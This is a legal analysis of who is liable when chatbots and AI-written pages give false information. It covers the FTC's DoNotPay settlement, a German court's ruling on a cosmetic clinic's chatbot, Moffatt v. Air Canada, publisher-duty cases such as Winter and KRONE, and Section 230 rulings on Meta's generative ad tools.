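DoNotPay sold subscriptions to an online service it called "the world's first robot lawyer". Its chatbot gave legal advice and generated documents. According to the FTC (2025), the company never tested whether the chatbot did this as well as a human lawyer, and did not hire lawyers to check the quality of its legal features.

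In letters to commenters on the proposed settlement, the FTC alleged that two other DoNotPay claims were false or misleading. The company had said that it could find legal violations on a small business's website using only the customer's email address. It had also advertised features as part of a general subscription that did not include them.

The FTC's commissioners voted 5–0 in January 2025 to approve the final order. DoNotPay had to pay $193,000 and notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order bars it from claiming, without evidence, that its service can replace a lawyer or any other professional. No court ruled on the allegations, and the company neither admitted nor denied them, according to ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

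The FTC's main allegation was that DoNotPay lacked evidence for its promise, so the agency did not have to prove that any particular document was wrong. That makes such cases much easier to bring than a subscriber's claim over a lost lawsuit, but it also limits what they achieve. DoNotPay can keep giving legal advice as long as it describes the service honestly, and a competitor with equally poor documents but more modest advertisements might have broken no advertising rule. A subscriber who lost a case because of a bad document could expect at most a share of the $193,000.

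### Aesthetify's chatbot

On May 12, 2026, the Oberlandesgericht Hamm, a German higher regional court, ruled on whether a company is responsible for what its chatbot says about it. Aesthetify runs a cosmetic clinic whose managing directors are two doctors publicly known as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025, someone asked the chatbot on the clinic's website whether the two doctors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, and it said yes. Asked about their titles, it called them specialists in aesthetic medicine, and later specialists in aesthetic treatments. Each time, it offered to book an appointment.

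Neither man had completed specialist training, and the second and third titles do not exist in Germany. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW demanded that the clinic sign a promise, backed by a penalty, not to repeat the claims. Aesthetify switched off the chatbot and had it reprogrammed, but refused to sign. The association sued under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading commercial conduct.

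The clinic argued that the answers were not its own acts because the chatbot worked autonomously and no human had decided its answers. An outside firm had built the chatbot using only the clinic's texts, which contained no false statement about the directors' qualifications. The clinic also argued that people know chatbots make mistakes and could have checked the doctors' profiles on the website.

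The judges rejected all of these arguments. They relied on a 2021 decision in which Germany's highest civil court had treated contracts assembled by software as the work of the company offering the software. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and could control what it said. The best evidence of that control was that the false answers stopped once the clinic, after the complaint, instructed the chatbot to answer neutrally and added a filter blocking the German word for "specialist". The chatbot was therefore a tool that the clinic used to talk to customers, not a third party whose conduct it merely had to supervise.

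The judges added that the clinic would have lost even under a test of reasonable care. People considering cosmetic procedures want to know whether the doctor is a specialist, so the clinic should have expected the question and made sure before launch that the chatbot answered it correctly. The judges also thought that many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and that the clinic would hardly have installed a chatbot if its customers distrusted chatbots. They did not decide what would happen if a user provoked a false answer with a leading question.

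The order bars the clinic from using the three titles for its directors, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The clinic also had to pay €260 towards the cost of the warning letter, plus interest and the costs of the case. The association did not ask for damages.

The ruling is not final. The judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) still listed it as not final in July. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case as "on appeal", but there was no public sign of a hearing or decision by early December. *KI-Chatbots* (2026) has already applied the ruling more widely, warning insurance brokers in November that they too are responsible for what their chatbots say.

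Härting, a German law firm, notes that operators can hardly foresee every answer and will often learn of a violation only after it happens. This is a fair objection to a penalty, but a weaker one to an order to stop. To get compensation under the same Act, a patient would have to show that the clinic was at least careless. The judges' remarks about an obvious question would help her show this.

The ruling would probably also cover some wrong medical advice. If the chatbot had told a patient on blood thinners that an injection carried no extra risk, and then offered an appointment, it would have misdescribed a service the clinic was selling. It is much less clear that the ruling would cover an answer unrelated to anything the clinic sells.

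### Health advertising rules that go beyond deception

Some advertising rules restrict claims even when they are true. In 2025 Aesthetify lost another case to the same association, this time under Germany's law on medical advertising. BRANDI's *Vorher-Nachher-Bilder bei medizinischen Beauty-Eingriffen unzulässig* (2025), a press release from the association's lawyers, reports that the Federal Court of Justice barred the clinic from using before-and-after pictures to advertise injections that reshape the nose or chin. The law aims to keep people from being drawn into medically unnecessary procedures, so the ban applies even when the pictures are accurate. A constitutional challenge to the ban was pending in June 2026, when the German Medical Association (Bundesärztekammer, 2026) gave its opinion on it.

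German courts also interpret advertising broadly. Apothekerkammer Nordrhein (2026), a regional chamber of pharmacists, reports a ruling against advertising for Voy, a platform that arranges prescriptions for weight-loss medicines. The advertising named no medicine, but the platform arranged only those prescriptions, and the press had reported that the celebrity involved used such products. The court asked whether the advertising was likely to increase demand for medicines, so a company could not avoid that test by having an AI model leave out the brand name.

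The United States allows companies to advertise prescription drugs to patients. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires those advertisements to present risks and benefits in fair balance and to include information on side effects and who should not take the drug. These rules apply to the drug's manufacturer, packer or distributor. The FDA could act if the maker of the blood thinner had commissioned the two-medicines article to promote its drug, but it could not use these rules against a website unconnected to those companies.

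The UK bans advertising prescription-only medicines to the public. For other health products, the Advertising Standards Authority, a self-regulatory body, applies a code that requires advertisers to hold documentary evidence for their claims and bars them from discouraging people from seeking essential treatment. The code covers what companies say about their products on their own websites. The Authority can have an advertisement withdrawn but cannot impose fines. Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority has had the power to fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

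### Financial promotions in the UK

The UK controls who may advertise investments as well as what they say. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a business may not invite or induce people to invest unless it is authorized, an authorized firm has approved the text, or an exemption applies. Breaking the rule is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The restriction also covers many consumer loans. Promotions by authorized firms must be "fair, clear and not misleading".

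An unauthorized website could therefore commit an offence by publishing an accurate AI-written page that urges readers to buy a particular fund. Unlike most advertising law, the Act also gives customers a remedy. Someone who invests because of an unlawful promotion can usually get out of the agreement, recover the money and claim compensation for losses.

The rule has less effect on ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong limit for tax-free savings, because they don't invite anyone to invest.

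### Three generated pages

Suppose a company uses one AI writing tool to make three pages. The first sells the company's own herbal capsules and wrongly describes them as safe to take with blood thinners. The second ranks loans for people with poor credit and earns a commission on each application. It lists the top loan's interest rate as 9%, but the lender charges 29%. The third is the two-medicines article, which earns money only from display advertisements that an outside network places beside the text.

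| Rules | Capsule page | Loan page | Display-advertising page |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC rules on deception | Apply | Apply to claims that promote the loans | Probably do not apply |
| FTC evidence standard for health claims | Applies | No health claim | Probably does not apply |
| Disclosure of commission | None to disclose | Required | None to disclose |
| UK advertising code | Applies | Applies | Does not apply to editorial text |
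| UK financial promotion rules | Do not apply | Probably apply | Do not apply |
| German Unfair Competition Act | Applies | Applies | Probably does not apply |

The capsule page is the easy case because the company is selling the product, so it needs evidence that the capsules are safe to take with blood thinners, whether a person or an AI wrote the sentence. The FTC could order the company to stop making the claim and in some cases seek refunds for customers. An injured customer would have to sue under another law, because individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act.

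On the loan page, disclosing the commission would not excuse the false interest rate. The ranking might also be deceptive if lenders can buy a higher place. In 2020 LendEDU, an American website that compared student loans and other financial products, agreed to pay $350,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had sold positions in rankings it presented as objective.

If the same page also gave the wrong deadline for disputing a debt, that error would be harder to classify. The FTC could treat it as part of the sales pitch if it made borrowing seem more urgent. If it had nothing to do with the loans, the company could argue that it was ordinary information that happened to be near an affiliate link. A publisher could strengthen that argument by putting general advice and loan rankings on separate pages.

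The third page may fall outside all of these rules because its publisher is not promoting either medicine, even though its false sentence is as dangerous as the one about the capsules. If the painkiller's manufacturer has a banner beside the article, it is responsible for the banner but not for an article it neither paid for nor used in its marketing. The German Act requires a direct and objective connection with selling goods or services, and income from unrelated banners probably does not create one. Responsibility for the banners is a separate issue, which also arises with fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta.

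European medicines law is slightly stricter. In *Damgaard* (2009), the EU's highest court held that someone with no ties to a manufacturer can still be advertising a medicine. But the text must be designed to promote the medicine, and an article answering a question about drug interactions normally isn't.

The FTC could still argue that the publisher deceived readers about its own website if, for example, it falsely advertised that pharmacists check every article. The publisher might contest this because readers pay nothing for the service. Even if the FTC won, the order could require the publisher only to remove the claim about pharmacists, and the article could stay online.

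An AI search summary is much like the third page, because an answer about two medicines does not promote either of them unless someone has paid for it.

The gap exists for a good reason, since without it a government agency could decide whether each health article, including one criticizing official medical advice, had enough evidence behind it. But the gap also lets publishers avoid the rules. If a publisher finds it too expensive to check its product claims, it can drop the products and earn its money from display advertising instead.

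## A publisher's duty to readers who rely on wrong information

The publisher of the two-medicines article doesn't sell the medicines or treat patients, so regulators probably won't act against it. The injured man would have to sue it himself. To win a negligence claim, he must show that the publisher owed him a duty of care. American courts have almost always refused to impose that duty on publishers of books and newspapers, even when readers were severely injured.

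### The mushroom guide

Two mushroom enthusiasts bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to help them collect wild mushrooms to eat. In 1988 they relied on its descriptions to decide which ones were safe, cooked and ate what they had picked, and became critically ill. Both needed liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, G.P. Putnam's Sons, alleging that the book was misleading about how to identify the deadliest species. Two British authors had written the book, and Putnam had bought copies from a British publisher without editing the text.

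In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied California law and ruled against readers who sued the publisher. It rejected strict product liability because a book's ideas and expression are not a product, though its paper and print may be. The judges feared that people would stop sharing ideas if they had to pay for harmful errors however careful they had been. The readers suggested limiting liability to books that give instructions for dangerous activities, but the judges thought this limit would be impossible to maintain because so many books suggest that readers do something.

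The negligence claim failed because the judges found that a publisher has no duty to investigate the accuracy of what it publishes. They cited similar claims that had failed, including ones over a fatal diet book, a constipation remedy in a nursing textbook and a metalworking recipe that caused an explosion. They also refused to require a warning that the book was incomplete, because Putnam would have had to investigate the text to know what to warn about.

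The judges accepted that a publisher can take on a duty voluntarily. Their example was the magazine *Good Housekeeping*, which had examined a product and given it a seal of approval.

### Aeronautical charts

Chart publishers have fared worse. In August 1975 Willard Wahlund, an airline pilot, was flying his own plane with his father and six-year-old son. His chart, published by Jeppesen, showed a full instrument landing system at the airport in Martinsburg, West Virginia. The airport had the radio beam that lines a plane up with the runway, but not the one that guides its descent. The plane hit a ridge and all three died. A jury found the chart defective and Jeppesen negligent, and awarded the pilot's estate $1.5 million.

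The Second Circuit upheld the verdict against Jeppesen in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1983). Jeppesen argued that it provided a service, not a product. The judges disagreed because the company mass-produced its charts without tailoring them to individual buyers. It could treat accidents as a cost of production and insure against them.

*Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co* (California Court of Appeal, 1985) concerned a jet that hit a 2,257-foot hill near an airport in New York State. Jeppesen's chart omitted the hill and showed a lower one nearby, although its manual required staff to chart the highest points. The jury had cleared Jeppesen of negligence, but the appeals court ruled that the jury should also have considered strict liability and sent the case back. The court noted that adding the hill would apparently have cost very little.

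Mass production can't explain why the chart cases came out differently from *Winter*, since publishers mass-produce books too. The court in *Winter* reasoned that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass, while the mushroom guide was like a book on how to use a compass. This distinction is not very convincing, because a mushroom hunter compares the description with the mushroom in his hand and acts on the result, much as a pilot does with a chart.

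A reader would use a one-line answer about two medicines the way a pilot uses an aeronautical chart, and a table of drug interactions looks even more like a chart. But the plaintiffs in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* compared a mushroom guide to these charts and lost, so a court that followed the case would probably treat an AI-written article about medicines as a book.

### The horseradish poultice

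The EU's highest court also refused to impose strict liability, for a different reason. On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper ran a column by a member of a religious order who was an expert in herbal medicine. The column recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept the horseradish on her ankle for about three hours, until a toxic skin reaction caused her severe pain. She sued the publisher and lost twice. Austria's supreme court then asked the EU court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

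A newspaper that printed inaccurate health advice about horseradish was not a defective product, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). Whether a product is defective depends on its own characteristics, including how the maker presents it and how people use it. The advice did not concern the newspaper itself and was a service that the newspaper carried, so the publisher, printer and author were not strictly liable for it. *Product Liability for Information products?*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the reasoning. The ruling interpreted a 1985 directive, which the EU is replacing with rules that also cover software.

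Unlike *Winter*, the ruling did not exclude negligence claims. The court said that claims on other grounds, such as fault, might still be available, which leaves the matter to national law.

### Careless statements and special relationships

Negligent misrepresentation is a claim for harm caused by a careless false statement. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, an Arizona legal text, quotes the version in the Restatement, an influential summary of American law. That version applies to businesses that carelessly supply false information to guide other people's business transactions. It covers only financial loss, and only for a limited group of people whom the business meant to guide. In New York, the claimant needs a "special relationship" with the speaker, close enough to give the claimant a right to rely on the statement.

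News publishers generally owe no duty to readers who rely on wrong information. In *Jaillet v. Cashman* (1921), an investor saw a false report of a Supreme Court tax ruling on his broker's news ticker and sold his stocks just before the market rose. A New York court rejected his claim because allowing it would have made the news service liable to an unlimited number of readers. New York courts still describe this as the general rule.

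In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), the court applied the rule for newspapers to an online news service. A law student subscribed to the service, which let him search for news by computer at $3 a minute. He said he lost money because a report on a Canadian oil company failed to mention that its prices were in Canadian dollars. Judge Lewis Friedman saw no real difference between the student and someone who buys a newspaper, since more than 200,000 people had the same subscription. He thought new technology justified a new rule only if it changed the substance of the transaction.

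A company that answers a customer's question about its own services is in a different position from a publisher. Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares after their grandmother died. The chatbot said Moffatt could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days, but it linked to a page saying the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt booked two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused a partial refund.

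In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for inaccurate information its chatbot gave Moffatt. Moffatt had to prove a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance and a resulting loss. The tribunal found a duty of care because Moffatt was the airline's customer. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was simply part of the airline's website. The tribunal also found that customers did not have to check one part of the website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

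The case is a weak precedent. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. But the German court in the Aesthetify case also held a company responsible for its chatbot, and California has since passed AB 316, which, as DLA Piper explains, prevents a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. A health publisher sued in California therefore could not use that defence. The injured man would still have to show that the publisher owed him a duty, even though he was never its customer.

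### Leaflets from the pharmacy

The real cases closest to the two-medicines example concern the leaflets that American pharmacies hand out with prescriptions. Independent companies write these leaflets, and the government does not review them.

Bruce Rivera died by suicide soon after he began taking the antidepressant Paxil. His family sued First DataBank, which had published a leaflet about the drug, because they thought the leaflet's suicide warnings were confusing and hard to find. The California Court of Appeal ruled against them in *Rivera v. First Databank, Inc* (2010). It held that the publisher owed them no duty because it neither made nor dispensed the drug, and the leaflet told patients that it was only a summary. The family had also produced no evidence that anything in the leaflet was false.

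Kathleen Hardin's case got further. She went blind and suffered severe scarring after taking lamotrigine, an epilepsy drug that can cause a dangerous skin reaction. The leaflet from her Safeway pharmacy, printed with software from a company called PDX, omitted a warning about serious and sometimes fatal rashes. In 2005 PDX had changed the software so that pharmacies could print only the full leaflet, but Safeway wanted the shorter version, which left out the section containing this warning. PDX restored the shorter version after Safeway agreed to release PDX from liability and cover its losses.

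In *Hardin v. PDX, Inc.* (2014), the California Court of Appeal allowed Hardin's claim against PDX to proceed. The court relied on the doctrine of negligent undertaking. A company that agrees to provide a service, and should recognize that the service is necessary to protect other people, can be liable to them if its carelessness increases the danger. Hardin had evidence that PDX knew the short leaflet could put patients at risk. The leaflet's advice to consult a doctor did not remove the duty, though it might help PDX show that it had been careful enough.

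This early ruling required only a minimal case from Hardin and did not find PDX liable. The trial judge had already dismissed her claim against the company that wrote the leaflet, because of *Rivera*. Boranian (2014), on a blog about drug litigation, thought the claim against PDX should have failed too, because such companies do not make or sell medicines and have no contact with patients. *Software Manufacturer Denied Section 230 Immunity* (2014), on Eric Goldman's blog, criticized a separate part of the ruling, which denied PDX protection under Section 230.

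### The argument for a duty to check generated text

No court appears to have decided whether the publisher of mass-generated articles must check them. The argument that it must has four premises:

1. The publisher knows that some of its unread articles will be wrong, and that errors on medical pages can injure people.
2. No author vouches for the text.
3. The publisher could have had the dangerous pages checked, but skipped this to save money.
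4. A business that knowingly creates a risk of physical injury, and could reduce it at reasonable cost, owes a duty of care to the people it endangers.

If all four premises are true, the publisher owes its readers a duty to have those pages checked. The last premise is fairly ordinary negligence law when the danger comes from machines or food. Courts have made an exception for published words, so the argument depends on whether their reasons still apply when nobody read the words before publication.

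**Knowing the error rate.** Nothing in *Winter* suggests that Putnam had reason to doubt the mushroom guide. A publisher with forty thousand unread articles has reason to expect that some contain dangerous errors, much as a bottling plant knows that some of its bottles will be contaminated. If, hypothetically, one article in a hundred contained such an error, the publisher would have 400 dangerous articles online. Without a published error rate for such articles, the injured man would need the publisher's records or an expert's review of a sample to estimate it.

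Courts have also excused publishers who must have expected some errors. In the Second Circuit's *First Equity Corporation of Florida v. Standard & Poor's Corporation* (1989), investors claimed they lost more than $200,000 because of a misleading summary of some airline securities. The publisher summarized thousands of complicated documents, so occasional mistakes were certain, and the judges treated this as a reason against liability. But the publisher also told subscribers that it made every effort to be accurate, which a publisher that reads none of its articles could hardly claim.

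The judges in *Winter* declined to make a publisher guarantee an author's facts. But a mass-generated article has no author whose knowledge the publisher could rely on, or whom the reader could sue instead. The publisher might reply that it relied on the writing tool, as Putnam relied on the British publisher. That is a poor excuse, because Google and others tell website owners to check everything AI generates.

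A harder comparison is a website that pays an anonymous freelancer $10 for each health article and posts the articles without reading them. The freelancer is an author, but readers are hardly better protected than if AI had written the articles. If the argument holds, it should probably cover that website too, because the danger comes from publishing unchecked medical advice in bulk, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

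**The cost of checking.** Suppose that 500 of the forty thousand articles are about combining medicines and that a pharmacist needs ten minutes to check each one. The work would take about 83 hours and cost roughly $5,800 at $70 an hour. That cost, like the cost of adding the missing hill to Jeppesen's chart, is small compared with the harm it could prevent. Saving money isn't wrongful in itself, however, and Putnam also saved money by not checking. The low cost would help prove that the publisher was careless, but a court considers carelessness only after it has found a duty.

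### Free speech and unlimited liability

The judges in *Winter* thought a duty to check would restrict the exchange of ideas. Friedman went further and held that the First Amendment bars liability for careless errors in the news, unless the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth.

One reply is that nobody believed the two medicines were safe together. A duty to check would not stop anyone from expressing an opinion, since the publisher could still post whatever it had read and believed. But readers also have an interest in receiving information, and a publisher that had to pay pharmacists to check its pages might delete the accurate ones along with the inaccurate ones.

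A court could compromise by holding publishers liable only for recklessness, but the usual definition doesn't fit AI-generated text well. At an earlier stage of *First Equity*, a judge required evidence that the publisher actually had serious doubts about the truth of the statement. A publisher that never reads its articles has no doubts about any particular sentence, so it would be safer from liability than an editor who read an article, doubted it and posted it anyway. To avoid that result, a court would have to treat the decision not to read the articles as reckless in itself.

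The other main objection is that a publisher could owe money to an unlimited number of strangers. In *First Equity*, the Second Circuit also worried about fraud, because anyone who lost money could claim to have read the summary. These fears make most sense for financial losses, since one false report can cost thousands of investors money at once. Far fewer people will suffer bleeding because an article led them to take two particular medicines. Reliance and causation are also hard to prove, which would discourage many false claims.

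The publisher also chose its readers to some extent by generating an article for people who asked this question. They are a narrower group than a newspaper's readers, though the student in *Daniel* had also searched for specific news, and that did not help his claim.

Publishers have a better argument in *First Equity*, where the judges thought that readers should bear the risk when they can easily check a summary against the original documents, as an investment firm can. A patient can't easily evaluate the medical research on a drug interaction, but a court might ask why he didn't call a pharmacist.

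These replies support, at most, a duty for pages that no qualified person has read and that could cause physical injury if wrong. They give little support to claims by a saver who relied on the wrong limit for tax-free accounts or a tenant who missed a deadline, because those losses are financial.

### Suing over the two-medicines article

In the United States, the injured man would probably lose a product liability claim against the publisher because of *Winter*. His negligence claim would also fail unless a court accepted a new duty of this kind. California's state courts could do so, since a federal court's reading of state law does not bind them. *Hardin* would help him, but its facts differ because PDX was providing a service to a pharmacy and knew which sections it was removing. *Hardin* would be a much closer precedent if the website had licensed its articles to a pharmacy chain to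 hand out with prescriptions.

A promise to check articles could also help a reader's claim. CNET and *Men's Journal* both said that people checked their AI-written articles. If a health website displayed a badge saying that pharmacists review every page, it might have taken on a duty of care, as *Good Housekeeping* did with its seal. But the man read only Google's summary and never saw the badge, so he couldn't say that he relied on it. A reader who opened the article, saw the badge and suffered the same injury would have a stronger claim, though a disclaimer on the page might weaken it.

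In the EU, a reader's strict liability claim under the 1985 directive would probably fail because of *KRONE*, and the reader would have to prove fault under national law.

The reader would have the strongest case if the publisher were the pharmacy that sold him the painkiller. If the chatbot on the pharmacy's website had told him he could take the pills with his blood thinner, he would, like Moffatt, be a customer who had asked a company about something it was selling him.

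## Section 230 and who counts as the author of AI text

Even if an American court decided that a publisher or search engine owed the injured man a duty of care, Section 230 could defeat his claim. Congress passed the statute in 1996, when people wrote nearly all online text. Whether it protects Google or a health publisher now depends on who counts as the provider of a sentence that a language model wrote.

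### What the statute covers

Under Section 230, a court may not treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that another "information content provider" supplied. A defendant must satisfy each part of that rule to be protected.

Few defendants have trouble showing that they provide an interactive computer service. The definition in *47 USCS § 230* includes any service or system that gives multiple users access to a server, so websites, hosting companies and search engines all qualify.

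To decide whether a claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, courts look at the duty that the defendant allegedly broke. If the only way to meet that duty was to monitor other people's posts, Section 230 bars the claim. This applies well beyond defamation. The Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) lists negligence and housing discrimination among the claims that courts have dismissed. But Section 230 would not protect a health website that falsely said pharmacists reviewed every page, because that statement was the website's own.

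The information must also come from someone other than the service. In an early case against America Online (AOL), an anonymous user posted messages that falsely linked a man to offensive material and gave his phone number. He received threats and asked AOL to take the messages down, but the company was slow to act. A federal appeals court still ruled for AOL, according to the law firm Benesch. A service can therefore keep its protection even after being told about a harmful post.

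Congress granted such broad immunity because some courts had held that a service that removed part of the offensive material on its network became liable for whatever it missed. The Ninth Circuit noted in *People of the State of California v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that these rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all. The statute has exceptions for federal crimes, intellectual property and a few other matters, but none for medical, legal or financial advice.

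### "In whole or in part"

*Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act* defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development of information". Two companies can therefore both be content providers of the same sentence, and a service that helped write it can lose its protection even if someone else wrote most of it.

Read literally, "development" could include correcting a spelling mistake or choosing a font, and almost no website would be protected. The Ninth Circuit addressed this problem in a 2008 case about Roommates.com, a site for people looking for shared housing. The site made users state characteristics protected by housing law, such as their sex, by choosing from a menu. According to the Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, the judges held that this gave the site an active role in creating discriminatory content. They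 left the site protected for what users wrote in an open comments box.

Under the resulting material contribution test, a service loses its protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality of the conduct". The judges gave the example of a website editor who deletes the word "not" from a message saying that someone did not steal a work of art. An editor who only fixed the punctuation would keep the protection. In a case about wrong advice, a court would have to ask whether the service helped make the statement false or dangerous.

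### The host, the list of links and the publisher

Section 230 clearly protects the company that rents server space to the health website in the two-medicines example. The company wrote none of the forty thousand articles and probably doesn't know what they contain.

Google is almost as safe when it only lists the article among its ordinary results, because courts generally treat ranking and recommending as ways of arranging other people's content. They have also protected search engines that alter the content slightly. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), an automatic extract in Google's results ran a man's name together with words from an unrelated child-indecency case, and the Sixth Circuit rejected his claim.

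The publisher is in a much weaker position because it ordered the article and posted it as its own. It could argue that the writing tool composed the false sentence, which would make the tool-maker "another" content provider and the publisher a mere user. That argument isn't frivolous, since the publisher supplied only a question about two medicines, which contained nothing false. But being responsible "in part" for content is a low threshold, and the article would not exist if the publisher had not decided to generate and post it. No court appears to have accepted this defence.

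Section 230 may protect a website that buys articles from freelancers. In *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998), a federal judge protected AOL from a defamation claim over a gossip column, even though AOL paid the columnist $3,000 a month. On that reasoning, a health site full of unchecked $10 freelance articles could be safer from lawsuits than one full of unchecked AI articles.

### Bouck and Suddeth

On March 24, 2026, Richard Seeborg, chief judge of the federal trial court in San Francisco, ruled on two lawsuits over fraudulent advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Both involved "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters promote a cheap share that they or their accomplices own and sell once the price rises. The advertisements led people into WhatsApp groups, where fake advisers told them what to buy.

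The plaintiffs in *Bouck v. Meta* bought shares in China Liberal Education Holdings. The price reached $7.90 on January 29, 2025. The next day, the market learned how many shares the fraudsters' accomplices held, and the price then fell to 15 cents. The investors put their losses at more than $300 million. One advertisement showed Savita Subramanian, a well-known strategist at Bank of America, apparently offering free training with daily returns of 30% to 40%.

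The investors argued that Meta had helped make the advertisements through three of its tools. Flexible Format chooses the layout and images, and Dynamic Creative mixes an advertiser's pictures and text into new combinations. Advantage+ Creative uses generative AI to write new text and alter images. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026), which reprints much of the ruling, describes a test in which a Reuters journalist asked Advantage+ Creative for an advertisement asking whether people were interested in making 10% a week. The tool produced several, including one that invited readers to "start earning steady weekly income with our proven system", a line the journalist had not written.

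Meta said that its tools were neutral and that the fraudsters had supplied everything unlawful. Seeborg disagreed, writing that the tool would not have produced such language without the fraudsters' prompts, "but that language is still the creation of Meta". He refused to dismiss the claims for negligence and aiding fraud. At that stage he had to assume that the investors' allegations were true, and nobody had yet proved that Meta's AI wrote any of the advertisements that fooled them.

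In *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (N.D. Cal. 2026), financial advisers sued Meta over advertisements in which fraudsters had used the advisers' names and faces. They alleged that the fraudsters uploaded finished advertisements, which Meta's software then showed to the people most likely to respond. The advisers argued that this amplification was a form of "development". Judge Seeborg held that it was only "facilitation", because the fraudsters alone had decided to impersonate anyone and Meta's targeting tools were neutral in themselves. Section 230 therefore barred most of the claims. It did not bar the claim for breach of contract, but that claim failed because Meta had not promised in its terms to do anything specific about fraudulent advertisements.

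Meta ran much the same advertising business in both cases. The outcomes differed because the investors alleged that Meta had written something, while the advisers made no such allegation. Seeborg let the advisers amend their complaint, and they dropped their claims about the advertisements and relied on impersonation inside WhatsApp groups. Meta called that concession "fatal", according to The Next Web's *Meta invokes Section 230 to kill a fake-investment-ad lawsuit* (2026), and Seeborg heard arguments on the new version in early August.

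### What Meta knew

Seeborg also ruled that a jury could find that Meta knew about the fraud, because the advertisements had passed its review system and were "facially ridiculous". Meta argued that software did most of the reviewing, but Seeborg thought this made no difference, since Meta had chosen to use software.

The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026), in *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says*, objects that this penalizes a company for having automated review instead of none. Her objection would apply to Google too, since it evidently screens its summaries. If screening counted as knowledge of whatever got through, Google would have a reason to screen less, which is the problem Congress was trying to solve in 1996. But Seeborg's reasoning may not extend that far, because a false sentence about two medicines looks like ordinary medical advice, whereas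 anyone can see that a promise of 40% a day is absurd.

### How the investors lost anyway

In June, Seeborg dismissed the investors' case under the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998. The act bars large state-law class actions that allege false statements in connection with buying or selling certain securities, including shares traded on the main American exchanges. Congress passed it to stop investors from using state law to avoid the strict federal rules on securities fraud.

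The investors' answer to Section 230 had brought their case under the 1998 law. They had argued that Meta was a content provider because it helped make the false statements, which made the case about Meta's own statements to people buying shares. They tried to argue that the advertisements had only lured them into the WhatsApp groups. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (N.D. Cal. 2026), Judge Seeborg replied that they wanted "to have it both ways", since the 1998 law applied if the advertisements mattered to their decision to buy, and Meta had not caused the losses if they didn't.

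WilmerHale (2026), the law firm that defended Meta, reported that Judge William Orrick dismissed two similar suits against the company on July 17. He agreed with Seeborg that the 1998 law barred the claims. The investors have filed notices of appeal, according to Mealey's *Investors Appeal Dismissal Of SLUSA Claims Against Meta* (2026).

The *Bouck* investors may still sue under federal securities law. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Cases Put Social Media Platforms at Securities Fraud Risk* treats such suits as a real danger for platforms. Eric Goldman, in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, doubts the investors will sue, because federal claims are hard to plead and even harder to win against Meta.

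The 1998 law doesn't apply to medical injuries, or normally to one saver suing over his own loss, so it wouldn't stop the man with the bleeding stomach from using Seeborg's reasoning about authorship. But no other judge has to follow that reasoning, because Seeborg is a trial judge and gave it in a preliminary ruling in a case he later dismissed.

### A search engine that writes the answer

An AI search summary partly resembles both of Seeborg's cases. Google's model composes new sentences, as Advantage+ Creative does, but it is supposed to take their content from other people's pages. Lawyers disagree about which fact matters more.

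**New text may be unprotected.** Goldman, who teaches law at Santa Clara University, says one way to read *Bouck* is that Section 230 does not cover anything new a model writes. Under that reading, it would still cover words the model copies exactly from its index or from the user. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch took a similar view at a hearing in 2023. The statute includes software tools that "pick, choose, analyze, or digest content", and Gorsuch said AI can produce material that "goes beyond" those activities, GZERO Media reports. His remark has no legal force, and the Court decided that case without interpreting Section 230. Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote the statute, have also said it does not cover generative AI.

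**A close paraphrase is protected.** The word "digest" can also help Google, since a summary is a kind of digest. But Congress used the word to define which software companies can be interactive computer services, so Google would still have to show that the information came from someone else. It has better support in *Marshall's Locksmith v. Google* (2019), in which search engines turned fraudulent locksmiths' false addresses into pins on a map. A federal appeals court held that the pins were still the locksmiths' information in another form. Google could argue the same about a summary that only rewords a page. Jess Miers, a law professor, argued in 2023 that Section 230 should protect tools such as ChatGPT, partly because they draw on users' prompts and other people's writing.

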